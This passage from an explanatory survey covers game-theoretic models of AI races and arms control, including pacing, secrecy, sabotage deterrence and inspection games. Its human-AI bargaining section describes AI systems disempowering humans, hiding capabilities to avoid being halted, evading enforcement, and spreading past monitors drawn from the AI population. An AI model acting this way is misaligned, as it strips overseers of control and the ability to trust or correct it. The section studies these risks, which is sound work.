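Firms in these equilibria respond only to the present state. This restriction rules out cooperation in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here a firm that speeds up moves ahead of its rival, so the rival can tell from the firm's position that it sped up, and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms use grim trigger, with permanent racing as the punishment. They assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the frontier runs ahead, so that racing is a credible response to a rival that races. Grim trigger then sustains permanent pacing if and only if, at every capability level along the way, each firm does at least as well by pacing as it would if both raced. With the profits used above, this condition gives the lower cutoff again, so the threat of permanent punishment doesn't extend the range of risks at which pacing is possible. The result does,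 however, cover a wider variety of profit functions.

Patience also matters less than in the running example. A firm that speeds up never gains a round's advantage, because its rival sees it and responds at once. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the hazard rises with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

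Cooperation between firms can also work against safety. When profits grow fast enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard (r + λ < α), Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Each threatens to race permanently if the other breaks the arrangement, and both earn more than they would by pacing, even though their development is risky. The example doesn't meet the condition, since r is 3 and α is 2, but the equilibrium shows that developers who can enforce agreements may not choose a safe one.

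Fudenberg and Koh work out how bad any equilibrium could be by calculating the least that a firm can be sure of earning. A firm can always race, but it may do better by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and, once ahead, has a reason to wait for safety to catch up. This better guarantee strengthens the same argument at an earlier date, and repeating the step gives a minimum payoff for every subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome with too much risk would leave the firms with less than this minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium. The probability of disaster by any given date therefore has an upper bound, provided that r > α, g > 1/2 and the firms start level on the safety threshold.

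When universal racing is an equilibrium, a ceiling on the risk across all equilibria can't be lower than the risk of racing. The calculation can therefore help only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and sometimes only when it is far above. With the example's profits and safety advancing at 0.9, the guarantee from pausing is still no better than racing at a constant hazard of 10, which is fifty times the upper cutoff.

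### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have internal models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a model becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed deployment lag, L. A firm can therefore race in secret for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can never close because neither firm can develop faster than full speed.

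Let B(L) be the value of cheating against a rival that paces until it discovers the breach, after a lag L, and then races forever. B(L) rises with L. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing is a Nash equilibrium only when L is no longer than L*, the lag at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it is an equilibrium at any lag, because each firm would pace even if it never learned what its rival was doing.

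The next table gives L* for the example's profits, assuming a constant hazard above the safety threshold because the hazard in the original example rises without limit.

| Hazard | Yearly rate, if one unit is 20 years | Longest lag, L* | In calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0 | None |
| 0.55 | 2.75% | 0.04 | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 3% | 0.09 | 21 months |
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.20 | 4 years |
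| 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.61 | 12 years |
| 1 or more | 5% or more | No limit | No limit |

A lag of a few months therefore prevents pacing only when the firms have little to gain from it. The permissible lags are shorter in a faster race. If profits, risk and discounting all moved five times as fast, the 10 months in the second row would become two months.

The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A real company could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research and extend its secret lead, and the system could cause a disaster before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company, though somebody would have to pay for the monitoring.

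### Can knowing more about a rival make things worse?

A shorter lag always helps pacing in this model. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), makes stopping permanent and finds that transparency has more mixed effects. In that paper's model, only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival had just stopped. With α = 2 and β = 1, that point is a hazard of 2. Stopping at a hazard of 1 would be best for the two firms together, so competition leads them to take twice the risk that is best for them, even though both are rational and fully informed.

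If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, neither can count on the other to respond in time, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. When the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, much like the committed builders in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms almost never race forever. At moderate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because with faster detection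 each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A large enough improvement restores that equilibrium.

Information about a rival's capability raises a different problem. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose a safety level s, between 0 and 1, once. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus s. The winner uses the technology safely with probability equal to its own s, and otherwise a disaster leaves both states with a payoff of 0. If the technology is used safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

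How much a lead is worth depends on how decisive the race is. In a highly decisive race, the state with the better performance almost certainly wins. If both states' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level approaches its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Making capabilities public reduces the danger when rivals are unequal but increases it when they are equal.

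When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners on safety because they assume they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them secret in less decisive races, but more dangerous in highly decisive ones. In their main simulation, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. A race in which states don't even know their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

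Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By contrast, the Americans learned from Sputnik's public success that they were narrowly behind in a race to which they had given low priority. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen as illustrations and it is hard to measure how wide a gap was or how decisive a race seemed at the time.

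The two approaches reach different conclusions about transparency largely because their players have different options. States in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues choose once and can't respond, so learning that a rival is close only raises the temptation to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding, so they can use information to make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that information could increase welfare where agreements are possible. Revealing how close AI developers are to one another is therefore safer if they already have an agreement that the information can help enforce.

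### Sharing technology with a laggard

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and the laggard catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This exchange resembles the central bargain of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. It needs no outside enforcement because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

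Stafford and Trager find that when technological supremacy is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate, so that the leader is willing to make concessions and the laggard is willing to accept them. If the gap is too small, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the laggard poses too little threat for the leader to concede anything.

If a leader pays a laggard to stay out of the race, the leader moves further ahead and eventually has no need to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. Sharing technology instead stops the gap from growing, so the laggard's threat to race remains credible. According to Stafford and Trager, such bargains can also work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

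The difficulty for AI is finding something valuable to share that doesn't help the laggard develop the technology it has renounced. Results in medicine or safety engineering may qualify, but general methods for training better models would not, because they would bring the laggard closer to that technology.

### Several developers and an uncertain risk

Frontier AI has more than two developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about when firms stop extends to any number of firms. Firms stop one after another, each knowing that the others will see it, until the last remaining firm prefers to stop too. This reasoning depends on every firm being rational and everyone knowing it. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing falls to about 81% for a firm with four rivals.

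The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which N laboratories compete for a prize, gives less reason for hope. If one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too when the prize, relative to what each has at stake, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. This threshold is zero for two laboratories, so the rival always slows down, but it is 3 for three laboratories and 15 for five. A conclusion drawn from two laboratories may therefore be wrong for five, even about whether rivals slow down or speed up. The paper also concludes that a voluntary pledge to a common slower speed would fail, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The same temptation exists in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and Fudenberg and Koh rely on retaliation over time to overcome it.

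In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can also develop at full speed whatever the leader does. In practice, followers learn a lot from leaders, and they have less to copy as they get closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a country that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's progress would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Slowing down first would then hurt the leader less than the model implies, at least for a while.

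A more serious simplification is that both firms know exactly how risk rises with capability and where the safety threshold lies. Suppose one firm in the example believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. Their average estimate of 0.65 is high enough for pacing, but the second firm would rather race whatever the first one does. Evidence about risk that persuades only the cautious developers is therefore not enough, because an agreement has to convince the most optimistic one. Firms that overestimate how far safety work has advanced could also keep to a pace they think is safe when it is already dangerous.

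Finally, the safety threshold advances without either firm investing in it. Real developers decide how much safety research to do, and each has a reason to leave it to the others if everyone benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this free-riding when the loser's safety also matters to the outcome. If winner and loser contribute equally and η is 0.9, states that don't know their own capabilities invest up to 45% less in safety than they would if only the winner's efforts counted. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

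If safety research depends on the developers' own spending, competition could slow it down, which would make pacing more expensive and harder to sustain. Outside funding for safety research that all developers can use would have the opposite effect. It would help less if researchers needed the newest models to make progress, since slowing capabilities would then slow safety work too.

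## What if one side could win outright?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a party that has been cheated can always respond. Fearon (2011) objects in *Arming and Arms Races* that this assumption leaves out the possibility of using the weapons. A state that keeps to a limit while its rival builds may lose a war and cease to exist, leaving nobody to punish the breach. Some strategists expect the first state with a sufficiently advanced AI to gain a comparable advantage.

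### When one breach can end the contest

Suppose that a defection in the running example brings permanent dominance with probability w, and that dominance is worth 5 in every later round. If the breakout fails, both sides defect from then on and get 1. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows w for any real weapon or AI system. A state keeps to the agreement if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(5w + 1 − w)/(1 − δ),

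which simplifies to

δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/2.

A chance of winning outright has the same effect as a lower discount factor, because the victim can retaliate only if it survives. Once w exceeds one half, the players cannot sustain cooperation, however patient they are.

Even when an agreement is possible, each state needs more trust to join it. The last column of the table gives the minimum probability that a state must assign to its rival following grim trigger, rather than always defecting, in order to join. The figures are for the case where neither side can win outright if both build at once.

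| Chance that a breach wins outright (w) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Trust needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 32% |
| 40% | 0.83 | 74% |
| More than 50% | None | Cooperation fails |

The limit of one half depends on the payoffs. If dominance is worth D per round, very patient states can cooperate only if w is below (R − P)/(D − P). Raising D from 5 to 9 lowers the limit to one quarter. The limit also falls if a failed breakout starts a race that one side must eventually win. Each side then has an even chance of getting 5 or 0 per round in the long run, so racing is worth about 2.5 per round instead of 1. This lowers the limit from one half to one fifth.

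### Why patience can make war more likely

Patience never harms an agreement in this example, but Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) find in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* that it can if a state can spend resources to eliminate its rival. They wanted to explain why disarmed peace is so rare even though the folk theorem allows it. To rule out failed diplomacy as the explanation, they assume that states always find the best equilibrium available.

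Two states dispute a resource that renews every year. Each decides how many arms to buy, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the total arms. After seeing each other's arms, they can divide the resource in proportion to their arms or fight, which destroys part of that year's supply. Arms last only one year. In some years, which both sides can recognise in advance, the winner of a war can also pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser.

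Without that last option, patience helps sustain cooperation, as it usually does. Even if war destroys nothing, two states with a δ of at least 2/3 can remain disarmed, because each expects a breach to lead to permanent conflict.

When one state can eliminate the other, a more patient state is more willing to attack, because the losses come at once and the benefits come later. Suppose the resource is worth 10 a year, a war destroys a fifth of that year's supply, and two unarmed states otherwise share it equally. When the chance to eliminate arises, a state that buys even a few arms will beat its unarmed rival. It gets 8 that year, minus a further one-time loss from eliminating its rival, and then 10 in every later year. At δ = 0.5, this is worth 18 before subtracting the further loss, compared with 10 from sharing, so a further loss of 8 is enough to deter the attack. At δ = 0.9, the figures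 are 98 and 50, and the further loss has to be 48. At δ = 0.95, it has to be 98.

States can respond by arming before they negotiate, and an armed settlement may hold for a while. But as δ approaches 1, war becomes unavoidable whenever elimination is possible and permanent. War is also extremely wasteful. With a δ of 0.9 and an elimination cost of 20, the winner would gain 78, and each side would spend 19.5 on arms. Each side's expected net gain would be 19.5, compared with 50 from sharing peacefully.

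The result is much weaker if the loser eventually recovers. If the loser has a 10% chance of recovering each year, the winner controls the whole resource for ten years on average. The winner then gains at most about 53 extra, however patient it is, so a high enough cost can deter elimination permanently. A state that recovers can also retaliate. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that this version can produce lasting cooperation or cycles of peace, war and recovery. Most of their historical examples are of this kind, such as the destruction of much of Iraq's military capacity in 1991.

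The permanent version therefore describes a danger that states have seldom faced. It also assumes that the winner suffers only a one-time loss. If a nuclear war left the winner with less than half of the original resource every year, patience would make sharing more attractive again.

### How many arms make a treaty safe?

In Fearon's model, weapons accumulate. In each period, two states decide whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. The winner eliminates the loser and takes part of its resources.

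Equal forces are stable if neither side could win by building one more unit before the other responds. If each side has *a* units, this requires (*a* + 1)/*a* to be less than *m*, so the lowest stable level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Lowest stable level for each side |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

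If m = 1.5, a state needs 1.5 times its rival's arms to win. When each side has two units, a state that builds one more has exactly that advantage. When each has three, building one more gives a ratio of only 4 to 3, so both sides stop. If the states value conquest enough and are patient enough to pay for the build-up, they both arm until they have three units each. If any advantage were enough to win, they would never stop.

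A treaty that sets a lower limit would fail here, because each side would expect the other to exceed it and attack. Fearon concludes that arms control has no role in preventing the build-up. Arms control could still help states monitor each other, which reduces how much either can build unseen and so lowers the stable level. If keeping weapons also costs money, it could help states cut their forces together when a lower level becomes safe.

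In this model, two equal states may fight at the start because reaching a safe level of arms would cost too much. Arming itself is not what makes war likely between them. In one example, an attacker's chance of winning rises with its share of the arms, and the first stable level is six units each. Two states with three units each would rather fight at even odds than pay for three more, but with four units each they keep building and remain at peace.

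Another risk arises when only one state wants territory. The other has to arm enough to deter it, but neither wants to pay for arms it turns out not to need. Since neither can be sure what the other will do, the defender may be caught unprepared. In five numerical examples, however, the chance of war is at most about 1.5%, and the defender usually arms more than the would-be conqueror.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) leaves more room for agreements. In this later model, arms also influence how states settle other disputes, so each state has a reason to acquire more than it needs for defence. States can agree to limit that competition, but if a treaty cuts arms too far, one of them would prefer to attack, even if both have complied with the treaty. Arming for deterrence is also costly, which makes peace less valuable and so increases the need for deterrence.

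For AI, the equivalent of m is the size of the lead needed to defeat a rival. If small leads are harmless, rivals can stay roughly even and have time to respond. But if a lead of a few months is enough to win, there may be no safe level at which to stop.

### Which game is an AI race?

People who disagree about an AI race often disagree about what the winner would get. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND make the value of winning an explicit part of their model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from disasters. A country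 that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 30%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 16 and a stag hunt if c is greater. In the stag hunt, a race is still an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates already faces the full risk and gains nothing from caution.

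Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version that ends when AGI arrives. With the same numbers and c = 10, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if fast and slow development are equally profitable until AGI arrives, grim trigger can sustain restraint in the repeated game when the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 62.5%. A country gains from a breach only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, while the race it starts exposes both countries to a disaster later. However, in this model a country that accelerates for one round gets no head start in the next. If its lead lasted, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating would be more tempting than the 62.5% threshold implies.

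The case for a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, starts from the assumptions of people who want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a race would be too dangerous for even the likely winner to want.

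One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before that happened. The rival might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. It might also hold back if it couldn't see the project, but such a large project is unlikely to stay hidden. If it held back because it thought it could win the race itself, then victory is far from certain.

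The winner might also lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in capabilities, because rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Katzke and Futerman argue that control would be hardest during such a jump, and that an AI able to defeat a superpower's military could also threaten its owner. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it extraordinary power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably be incompatible with liberal democracy.

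This is a good argument against assuming that victory is worth having, but it doesn't settle which game governments are in. That depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on this. Suppose a government that wins gets 5 if it keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, while mutual restraint is worth 3. It would prefer restraint only if the risk of losing control were above 40%. If losing control were worth −20 and defeat by a rival 0, a risk above 8% would be enough. A government that trusts its engineers, or fears its rival almost as much as an uncontrolled AI, may still want to race.

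The prisoner's dilemma reading can also include direct attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that in a single round each sabotages the other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition usually gives players more reason to cooperate, but in this model it adds to the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

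Two beliefs account for most of the difference between these readings.

| | The winner would probably keep control | The winner would probably lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **A lead would be decisive** | Prisoner's dilemma in which the victim may be unable to retaliate | Stag hunt: each side races only if it expects the other to |
| **A lead would not be decisive** | Ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma | Restraint may be best whatever the rival does |

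Fearon doubts that a lead would be decisive against a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its command systems from computer networks. If this is right, w is small among well-armed nuclear states, and the threat of retaliation keeps much of its force. The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't rule out economic dominance or slow changes in military strength that stop short of conquest.

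But governments will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that a state might attack because it fears that a rival is close to a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible.

### Can the threat of sabotage restore retaliation?

If retaliation after a breakout would come too late, a state could try to stop the breakout before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare to nuclear deterrence. Rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, so a state has little reason to start a project it expects to fail.

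In the running example, sabotage reduces the chance that a breakout wins. Suppose that chance would otherwise be 80%, which is far too high for an agreement. At δ = 0.9, cooperation becomes possible again if sabotage stops the breakout at least 44% of the time, provided the cheater gets only one attempt.

Critics argue that the threat of sabotage does not create a stable equilibrium in which states refrain from racing. A nuclear war destroys the attacker, but a state whose project is sabotaged can repair the damage and try again. The threat is also uncertain, and states may disagree about which projects justify sabotage. A state that sees sole possession of superintelligence as almost infinitely valuable may race even if its chance of success is small.

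In the example, if a state can try again every year and its rival responds only with sabotage, sabotage has to work about 91% of the time. If the state gets only one attempt but dominance is worth 50 a round instead of 5, sabotage has to work about 95% of the time. If the prize were infinite, sabotage would have to work every time.

One reply to the critics is that deterrence doesn't require destroying the side that cheats, as long as cheating is unlikely enough to succeed. If sabotage is reliable and repeatable, restraint can be an equilibrium for any finite prize, so the critics are wrong to say that no such equilibrium can exist. Their objection is much stronger in practice, because few covert operations against a well-defended target are likely to work nine times out of ten.

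A state must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, stopping a breakout for certain is worth 7.2 points to the victim. If the victim expects sabotage to start a war that would lose it more than 7.2 points, its threat isn't credible. The victim also has to act within the response window.

A state could be tempted to cheat by secretly sabotaging a rival that was keeping to the agreement. Mueller notes that the victim may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment. To prevent them, Mueller considers hardening and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. But hardened, hidden facilities would also protect a state that was breaking the agreement, which would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent.

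Other strategists would rather make defeat less likely. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. In the example, both approaches lower w without requiring anyone to attack. They seem safer than relying on sabotage, although a defence against capabilities that don't yet exist is hard to plan or test.

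### Bargains between humans and AI systems

The same problem arises if one of the players is an AI system. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model a conflict between humanity and an AI with different goals. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI can attack by trying to disempower humans. The payoffs are 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, in the same proportions as in the running example, so each side attacks even though both would prefer peace.

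Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make contracts and own property. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, and each side would lose future gains by attacking. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 4 per round, very patient players could cooperate as long as the chance of winning outright was below three quarters, instead of one half. The proposal doesn't require humans to give the AI the right goals first, which makes it attractive if nobody knows how to do that reliably.

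*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that such bargains fail as AI systems stop needing humans. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI may give humans a share because it needs their labour, institutions and infrastructure, or because it cares about them. Mohseni judges the outcome by whether humans end up better off than they were before AI.

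Suppose humans need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before, and that this is also enough to keep them working. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them that much only if it would produce less than 80% as much without their cooperation. The AI's total output doesn't affect this threshold, because greater capability increases what it gains from cooperation and what it can produce alone in the same proportion.

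Humans could also keep their share by threatening to destroy some of what the AI could produce. If the AI no longer needs them at all, they must be able to destroy more than 20% of it. Damage equal to 30% of the AI's output today would equal only 3% after that output had grown tenfold. Bargaining can then leave humans worse off than they were before AI, even without any fighting, because it guarantees them only what they would get if negotiations failed.

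Humans might foresee this and stop the AI's development while they still can, even if both sides would gain from continuing on fair terms. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but the AI may later be able to evade enforcement. Mohseni adds that a rule to halt only highly capable systems gives every such system, including one that cares about humans, a reason to hide its abilities.

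Competition between AI systems creates another difficulty, which resembles the evolutionary test. Suppose cooperative systems leave humans 20% of their resources, while uncooperative systems keep everything and grow faster. If monitors catch 30% of the uncooperative systems and confiscate half of what they have, the expected penalty is only 15%, so these systems spread. If monitors catch half of them, the expected penalty is 25% and they die out when rare. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, uncooperative systems can still take over once they exceed 20% of it.

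One objection to Mohseni's conclusion is that humans may keep finding work in which they have a comparative advantage, even if AI is better at everything. Mohseni replies that their work must still be worth more than the share they need. Others are that growth could make that share very small, and that an AI with limited goals might have no reason to take what humans already own. Mohseni accepts both possibilities but doubts that they apply to an AI that can always use more resources. Mohseni's argument also assumes, without proof, that AI systems will become independent of humans as they become more capable.

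Salib and Goldstein avoid part of the disagreement by setting aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans. Mohseni answers that legal rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trade than from breaking the law. After that, another AI would have to enforce the law, or the AI itself would have to be built to obey it, and either solution depends on an AI's goals. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could still work while humans and AI systems need each other. Mohseni recommends using that period to develop commitments that will bind AI systems later, because humans will have less power to negotiate them once the systems can manage without humans.

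## How much monitoring does an agreement need, and can it last?

A state can answer a breach only if it finds out in time. Suppose a state that cheats ends up with 5 points per round if its rival finds out too late and 1 if its rival finds out in time, while mutual compliance is worth 3. If q is the chance of timely discovery, complying is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q),

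so q must be at least one half. In general it must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction that gives the lowest discount factor under grim trigger. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to catch every breach, but it costs money and can expose secrets.

### Why inspectors and cheats both act at random

Inspection games model an inspector who can check only sometimes and another party that gains by breaking the rules unless caught. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If nobody checked tickets, passengers who cared only about money wouldn't buy them. If everybody bought tickets, checking them would waste money, so the inspectors would stop, and passengers would stop paying again. Because no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

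If the fare is f, the fine is b and each check costs e, inspectors check a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b of passengers don't pay. With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers don't pay.

In Avenhaus's model of arms control, inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which hurt both sides. Suppose a state gains 2 from an undetected breach and loses 2 from a detected one, as in the running example. The inspector loses 10 from an undetected breach and 5 from a detected one, and each side loses 1 from a false alarm. If the state has cheated, an inspection detects the breach 80% of the time, and if it has complied, an inspection raises a false alarm 5% of the time. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects about 63% of the time and the state cheats about 1.2% of the time.

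In this model, how often the state cheats depends on the inspector's payoffs, not the state's own, so harsher penalties lead to fewer inspections but don't improve compliance. If the penalty for a detected breach doubled, the inspector would visit only 42% of the time, and the state would cheat just as often as before.

Compliance improves if the inspector can commit in advance to how often it will inspect. If it announces that it will visit slightly more than 63% of the time, whatever it expects to find, and the state believes it, the state's best choice is always to comply. The inspecting side's expected loss then falls from 0.12 to 0.03, because only the false alarms remain. Avenhaus calls this inspector leadership. A treaty that requires an agency to carry out a set programme of inspections has roughly this effect, and makes it harder for governments to cut inspections after years without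 a violation.

The timing of visits also matters, because a treaty with a fixed quota of inspections is weakest once the inspectors have used up the quota. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods and the inspected state can count them. Suppose there are two periods and one visit. The state can cheat at most once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the inspector catches it, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. The inspector should use its visit in the first period a third of the time, and whenever it does, the state can safely cheat in the second. Over the two periods, the state cheats about 56% of the time. If the inspector commits to the same odds, the state complies as long as a visit remains, so it cheats only a third of the time.

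Inspectors also have to look in the right places. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) represents the ways of acquiring a weapon as paths through a network, and the state's strategy in the inspection game is its choice of path. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put most effort where a state would gain most from cheating, and that cheats will concentrate on the same places. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds the response window, which it calls the critical time. Inspectors have to find a violation within this time for the agreement to serve its purpose.

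### How much can a state let inspectors see?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their arms because inspectors who check compliance also see things that would help their own government win a war. According to the paper, the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare, since a state that wants to prove its compliance can let in the other side's inspectors, at a tiny fraction of what an arms race costs.

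In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly invest in arms, and the other can respond by attacking, arming itself or offering a more generous settlement. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring. For a deal to work, monitoring must make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

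A simplified version with the running payoffs shows how the two requirements can conflict. Deterrence needs at least a 50% chance of discovery. Suppose an attack is worth 1 point per round to the monitoring state if it has no inspectors in the country. Each ten percentage points that inspections add to the chance of discovery also add 0.3 points to the value of an attack. Compliance is worth 3 points, so the inspected state is safe as long as the chance of discovery stays below about 67%. Inspections that keep this chance between 50% and 67% therefore meet both requirements. If each ten percentage points add 0.5 points instead, the inspected state is safe only up to 40%, and no level of inspection meets both requirements.

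Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however tempting a breach was and however slow the response to it. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so neither would lose anything by trying a deal. The conflict between detecting breaches and protecting military secrets is worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to search more places more closely. It is also worse if the inspected sites hold other secrets.

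A state that can monitor its rival well enough without the rival's help needs no inspections. The theory therefore predicts three possible outcomes: a treaty without inspections, a treaty with them, or no treaty. The table gives Coe and Vaynman's reading of their cases.

| Case | Could rivals check without inspections? | Did inspections seem safe? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
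| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | No | No treaty |
| US proposal to freeze missile numbers, 1964 | No | No | No treaty |
| First US–Soviet treaty on missile numbers (SALT I) | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Treaty without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | No | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Yes | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | No | No lasting deal, then war |

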